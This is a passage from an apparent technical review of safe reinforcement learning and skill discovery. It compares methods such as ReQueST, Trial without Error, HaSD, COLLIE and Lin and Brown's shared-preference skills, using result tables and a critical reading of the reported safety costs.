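where J measures how useful the trajectory would be to label, p(τ) is its probability under the model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One favours trajectories on which the classifiers disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike those already labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, which gives people a chance to correct the classifiers when they mistake bad behaviour for good. The fourth looks for the lowest predicted reward and so supplies examples of unsafe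 states, which are otherwise rare.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. The planner weights these values by the predicted probabilities. If the classifiers give a step a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being neutral and 10% of being unsafe, its reward is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the planner would choose a neutral step instead.

During training, the agent in this task started in the lower left corner of a square, near the goal and far from a trap in the upper right. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used human labels only for real behaviour from the training environment. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test episodes. ReQueST's classifiers recognised every unsafe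 state, and its agent never entered the trap.

Labelling imagined trajectories also corrected a mistake that would have led the agent towards the trap. The first recordings showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The classifiers extrapolated that states even further up and to the right would be better. ReQueST then generated trajectories in that corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

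This is good evidence that people's answers can teach an agent about a hazard it has never visited, but weaker evidence that the agent can learn safely from scratch, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of this environment by hand. Each imagined trajectory was a single jump from the start to any point in the square, including points inside the trap. A model learned from experience may be wrong about places the agent has never been. In a second task, a car-racing game played from images, the model was learned from random driving, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may enter unsafe states while collecting such data. They suggest reusing the model for many later tasks, so that the risk is spread over all of them, or training it on safe demonstrations and recordings of past failures.

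The comparison also doesn't show that ReQueST reduces unsafe visits during training, because the other two methods rarely visited the trap either. That is why they learned nothing about it. When the navigation test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Simulated users gave all the answers.

Asking people about imagined movements would suit skill discovery well if the agent had a good model, because people could reject a new movement before a physical robot tried it. HaSD and COLLIE don't do this.

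### Blocking the action

The other early approach puts a person between the agent and the environment. In *Trial without Error* (2018), by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking. The blocked actions gave the classifier examples of danger without causing actual harm.

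The person watched for about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this was enough to prevent all of them without slowing learning. When they were more complex, the classifier prevented some but not all of them, and the agent found situations where the classifier failed. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the human labour would become infeasible in harder environments.

Rare hazards are the main reason a person has to watch the agent for so long. If a classifier needs 500 examples of blocked actions and the agent proposes a dangerous one every 1,000 steps, the person has to watch 500,000 steps, or about seven hours at 20 steps per second. If dangerous actions are ten times rarer, the person has to watch for 69 hours. Watching an entire COLLIE run on Ant would take 222 hours.

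Skill discovery would probably make blocking harder still. An agent that plays one game settles into a routine, so its behaviour comes to resemble the classifier's training data, but skill discovery keeps rewarding behaviour unlike what came before. Timing is also a problem with robots. Once a person can see that a four-legged robot is falling, there may be no joint torques that can stop the fall, so the person would have to step in earlier and would sometimes block harmless movements.

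### Collecting dangerous examples on purpose

Skill discovery can also produce the dangerous examples that another safety method needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studies agents that learn first from recordings and then by trial and error. From the recordings, the agent learns a safe set, a region of states in which it may explore. It also learns a model of the environment, which it uses to estimate whether a planned action is likely to violate a constraint.

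The recordings must include both successful attempts at the task and deliberate violations, because an agent that has seen only safe behaviour can't tell where the safe region ends. Engineers usually write a controller for each kind of recording, or people produce the recordings by hand. Quessy and colleagues instead used State-Marginal Matching, a skill discovery method based on DIAYN that also encourages the agent to visit a chosen distribution of states. Since each code z produces one kind of behaviour, they could sort the codes into those that reach the goal and those that violate a constraint, then generate as many recordings of each as they needed.

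They tested this on a simple task, moving a point around a block, and compared it with hand-designed controllers. They found it easy to generate a lot of data but hard to balance varied behaviour with good examples of the task, so variety alone evidently doesn't make a good training set for safe learning.

In separate experiments with hand-designed controllers, Quessy and colleagues measured how many recordings the agent needed. In the point task, the agent earned no reward with fewer than 125 recordings. Each failed attempt shrank the safe set until the agent expected every move to be unsafe. It then stayed at its starting position, safe but useless, like DIAYN's motionless Ant.

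The remedy is optimistic forgetting, which deletes the last 25 episodes from the training data if the agent's return over them is too low. With this change, 25 recordings were enough. However, a deleted episode may contain a collision that the agent ought to remember. The original recordings of violations stay in the data, which should limit the damage if they cover the same hazard.

This approach mostly moves unsafe visits to an earlier stage rather than reducing their total number. That is worthwhile if the earlier stage runs in a simulator and the later one on a physical robot, but it makes little sense if the same robot has to go through both stages.

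### Reaching 1,000 goals with HaSD's skills

Hussonnois and colleagues used a downstream task to test whether skills stay safe when a controller chooses among them. They trained controllers to reach goals in the circular room with four hazards. The agent started at a random safe position, had to reach another one, and received a reward only on arrival. At every step, the controller chose a code z, and the skill policy turned that code into a movement. The controller received no information about the hazards, so any avoidance of them had to come from the skills.

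For this test, Hussonnois and colleagues retrained the skills from random starting positions, because a controller would use them throughout the room. They tested each controller on 1,000 goals and averaged the results over nine training runs.

| Skills | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% ± 1.0 | 6.7 ± 0.5 |
| LSD | 99.5% ± 0.6 | 12.01 ± 0.3 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% ± 4.1 | 3.86 ± 1.23 |
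| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% ± 4.0 | 9.49 ± 2.0 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% ± 3.3 | 23.9 ± 7.2 |

HaSD's skills led to a 44% lower cost than LSD's, with a success rate only one percentage point lower. This is the clearest evidence that guidance during skill discovery can make a later controller safer, since the controller had no other source of safety information. But the cost with HaSD's skills was still 6.7. If each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, as in the simulated labeller's rule, the agent spent almost seven steps in hazards on an average trip.

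SMERL with learned preferences had the lowest cost, partly because its controller failed to reach nearly a third of the goals. The goals it missed may well have been the ones behind hazards. If the cost is an average over all 1,000 goals, it comes to 5.6 per goal reached for SMERL and 6.8 for HaSD, a much smaller gap than in the table. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute SMERL's failures to its narrower coverage, since a controller can't reach part of a room if none of its skills go there.

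SMERL was less safe with the labeller's true reward than with a learned estimate of it, and it isn't clear why. Under the true reward, an agent can make up for a short trip through a hazard by covering more distance, so optimising that reward more accurately wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer.

With DIAYN's skills, the agent reached the fewest goals and had by far the highest cost. It probably wandered for whole episodes without reaching a goal, and spent some of those episodes inside hazards. Skills that look harmless because they cover little ground can therefore be a poor basis for a controller that has to reach goals.

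Hussonnois and colleagues ran this test only in the two-dimensional room, where an agent can change direction in a single step. A robot with momentum can't, so a controller might be less able to correct a bad choice.

### What COLLIE's skills earned on Ant

Luan and colleagues tested their Ant skills without a controller by running randomly chosen skills in a task. The task gave 1 point per step for staying upright, added the larger of the robot's forward and sideways speeds, and subtracted 20 points for being in the same unsafe area as in skill training. The table shows the average score of the skills in each of the three tasks and the score of the best skill on Ant Range.

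| Skills | North, average | Hole, average | Range, average | Range, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −2,833.1 ± 1,539.3 | 209.9 ± 5.8 | 210.1 ± 5.9 | 244.7 ± 19.5 |
| LSD | −2,017.0 ± 1,493.8 | −34.1 ± 777.4 | −894.3 ± 456.0 | 474.7 ± 180.1 |
| METRA | −1,897.5 ± 1,431.8 | 224.1 ± 555.1 | −1,149.3 ± 275.6 | 265.3 ± 474.7 |
| Klemsdal's method, online version | −2,123.8 ± 1,078.9 | 43.8 ± 395.3 | −717.9 ± 582.3 | 489.1 ± 111.9 |
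| DoDont, rebuilt | 277.2 ± 1,519.2 | 333.4 ± 633.4 | −1,046.0 ± 374.5 | 540.3 ± 62.5 |
| COLLIE | 1,054.3 ± 376.8 | 650.7 ± 637.0 | −913.5 ± 715.6 | 673.6 ± 65.9 |
| Oracle | 1,111.1 ± 257.3 | 938.2 ± 201.8 | −595.7 ± 801.5 | 717.7 ± 28.9 |

On Ant North, COLLIE's average skill did almost as well as the oracle's and far better than METRA's. On Ant Hole, COLLIE also had the highest average apart from the oracle, although its results varied a lot between runs.

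Luan and colleagues claim that COLLIE has the highest average and best scores in all three tasks, but in their own Ant Range results its average skill scored −913.5, below LSD's −894.3 and the −717.9 of the online version of Klemsdal's method. These gaps are small given how much the runs varied. DIAYN scored 210.1, much higher than any of these and above the oracle. A DIAYN robot hardly moves, so it stays inside the circle and collects about 200 points for standing upright over 200 steps.

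The scores also give a rough idea of how long the robot spent outside the circle, which safe state coverage doesn't measure. An average COLLIE skill earned up to 200 points for staying upright and probably some more for speed, but its final score was −913.5. Since each unsafe step lost it 20 points, it must have spent at least 55 of its 200 steps outside, or more than a quarter of the episode. The oracle's average skill spent at least 40 steps outside. By comparison, 80.9% of the cells COLLIE visited and 94.3% of those the oracle visited were safe.

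Both sets of figures can be right if many skills make the robot walk just past the edge of the circle and stop there. The robot then visits few unsafe cells but spends a long time in them. COLLIE's weighted reward does not discourage this.

Excluding the oracle, COLLIE had the highest best-skill score in all three tasks. A user who can test many skills and keep one would therefore get a good result, even on Ant Range. But the test picks the best skill using a score that includes the safety penalty, so the user would need a way to detect unsafe states during reuse.

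### A controller for HalfCheetah

For HalfCheetah, Luan and colleagues trained a controller that chose a new skill every 25 steps, or eight times in a 200-step episode, while the skills stayed fixed. The robot earned 1 point for each step within 3 units of a goal and lost 20 points whenever it flipped. The goal could be up to 100 units away in either direction.

With COLLIE's skills, the controller scored 45.3 ± 15.8, close to the oracle's 47.5 ± 33.3. The best of the other methods scored 32.7 ± 31.9. COLLIE's lead over that method is modest compared with the variation between runs, but its results varied less.

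This score combines reaching the goal with staying upright. One flipped step cancels 20 steps at the goal, so a controller could score 45 by spending 45 steps there and never flipping, or by spending 85 steps there and two steps flipped. Luan and colleagues don't report the flips separately. Their controller also received the penalty during its own training, so it could learn to avoid dangerous skills by itself. The test shows that COLLIE's skills are useful for a task with a safety penalty, but HaSD's test, which has no such penalty, gives better evidence about the safety of the skills.

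### Safety rules that many people share

In the tests of HaSD and COLLIE, the controller faced the same hazards that had guided skill discovery. Lin and Brown studied how safety could carry over to tasks with different goals, using preferences from many people. Drivers want to go to different places, for example, but nearly all of them want to avoid a collision. Lin and Brown model each person's reward as

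r(s,a,z) = r_user(s,a,z) + r_share(s,a)

where z stands for what that person wants. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

They prove that everybody will prefer any safe segment to any unsafe one if

K > 2L · max|r_user|

where L is the number of steps in a segment. Suppose a segment has 50 steps and each step is worth between −1 and 1 to the user. An unsafe segment can then beat a safe one by at most 100 points on the user's own goals, so a penalty above 100 always outweighs the difference. This is a demanding assumption, because it means nobody would accept even a single unsafe step for any amount of progress. The labeller in HaSD's circular room doesn't satisfy it, since it sometimes prefers a path through a hazard to a shorter one around it.

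One option is to learn a single reward from everybody's answers and add it to the reward for a new task. But that learned reward also contains people's goals. If most of the answers come from people who like slow movement, it will favour slow movement even when the new task requires speed. Lin and Brown therefore combine skills instead of rewards:

1. An encoder network takes a set of answers from one person and compresses it into a code that represents what the person wants.
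2. A policy learns to act as the person with that code would prefer, so each code produces a skill.
3. A controller learns a new task from that task's reward alone by choosing a code at every step. It also receives a penalty for choosing codes unlike those the encoder usually produces.

The skills here come from people's preferences and recorded behaviour, and they differ because people want different things, with no intrinsic reward for variety. This means it isn't unsupervised skill discovery in the strict sense. But the controller works much as it does in HaSD's test, and it also receives no information about safety.

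Lin and Brown tested two versions in six simulated environments. Safe-VPL first learns a reward for each code and then a policy that maximises it, while Safe-CPL learns the policy directly from the preferences. The table gives averages over the six environments. A task reward of 1 matches an oracle that has the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 matches an agent trained on the task reward alone.

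| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned preference reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both versions removed at least 97% of the safety cost on average and kept more than 90% of the oracle's task reward. Safe-VPL did less well in the Reach environment, where it still had 17% of the safety cost of the agent trained on the task alone, compared with 4% for the oracle. A small test with chatbot replies gave similar results. The average rate of harmful choices fell from 0.24 to zero, while the task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

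When one group of people supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the method's average task reward and safety cost changed by less than 0.02, while the approach that adds rewards got worse by at least 0.1. Randomly reversed answers were a bigger problem. They raised the safety cost but hardly affected the task reward, so a user who checked only whether the robot did its job could miss the increase.

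Programs generated all the preferences, so the tasks shared a safety rule by design. Half of the agents that produced the recorded behaviour had trained without any safety reward, so this method also depends on earlier unsafe behaviour. It is a promising way to reuse safety information across tasks, but only for hazards that appear in the original recordings.

### Can combined skills come with a guarantee?

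None of these methods guarantees safety in practice when a controller combines skills. Lin and Brown come closest, proving that any combination of their skills is safe if people supply infinitely many preferences and every skill is optimal for the reward learned from those preferences. They also bound the number of violations when the skills are not optimal, and this bound rises as the skills get worse.

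The condition matters when, for example, a robot walks towards a pillar and has one skill that passes it on the left and another that passes it on the right. Each skill is safe on its own, but if the controller alternates between them at every step, the sideways movements cancel and the robot walks straight at the pillar. Optimal skills would still avoid the collision, because each would turn away in time from any position where that was possible. Learned skills may not, because both normally turn long before the pillar and so have had little training from directly in front of it.

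Holding each skill for longer, as Luan and colleagues did with 25 steps, makes this kind of cancellation less likely but delays the controller's response when a skill goes wrong. Hussonnois and colleagues used random starting positions, which train the skills in more of the places where a controller might switch. Kim, Kwon and colleagues went further by chaining random skills during training, but their robot still broke a limit in some episodes.

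Small risks also add up. If a skill has a 1% chance of a violation each time the controller uses it, an episode with eight independent choices has a 7.7% chance of at least one. A controller that learns from a task reward may cause violations more often, because it doesn't choose skills at random. Suppose three out of 100 skills take a shortcut through a hazard and the rest are safe. Testing skills at random would find a violation 3% of the time, but a controller rewarded for speed could learn to use the shortcut on every trip. Any safety test of reused skills therefore has to include the trained controller, and if a hazard is serious, the controller also needs a separate limit on what it may do.
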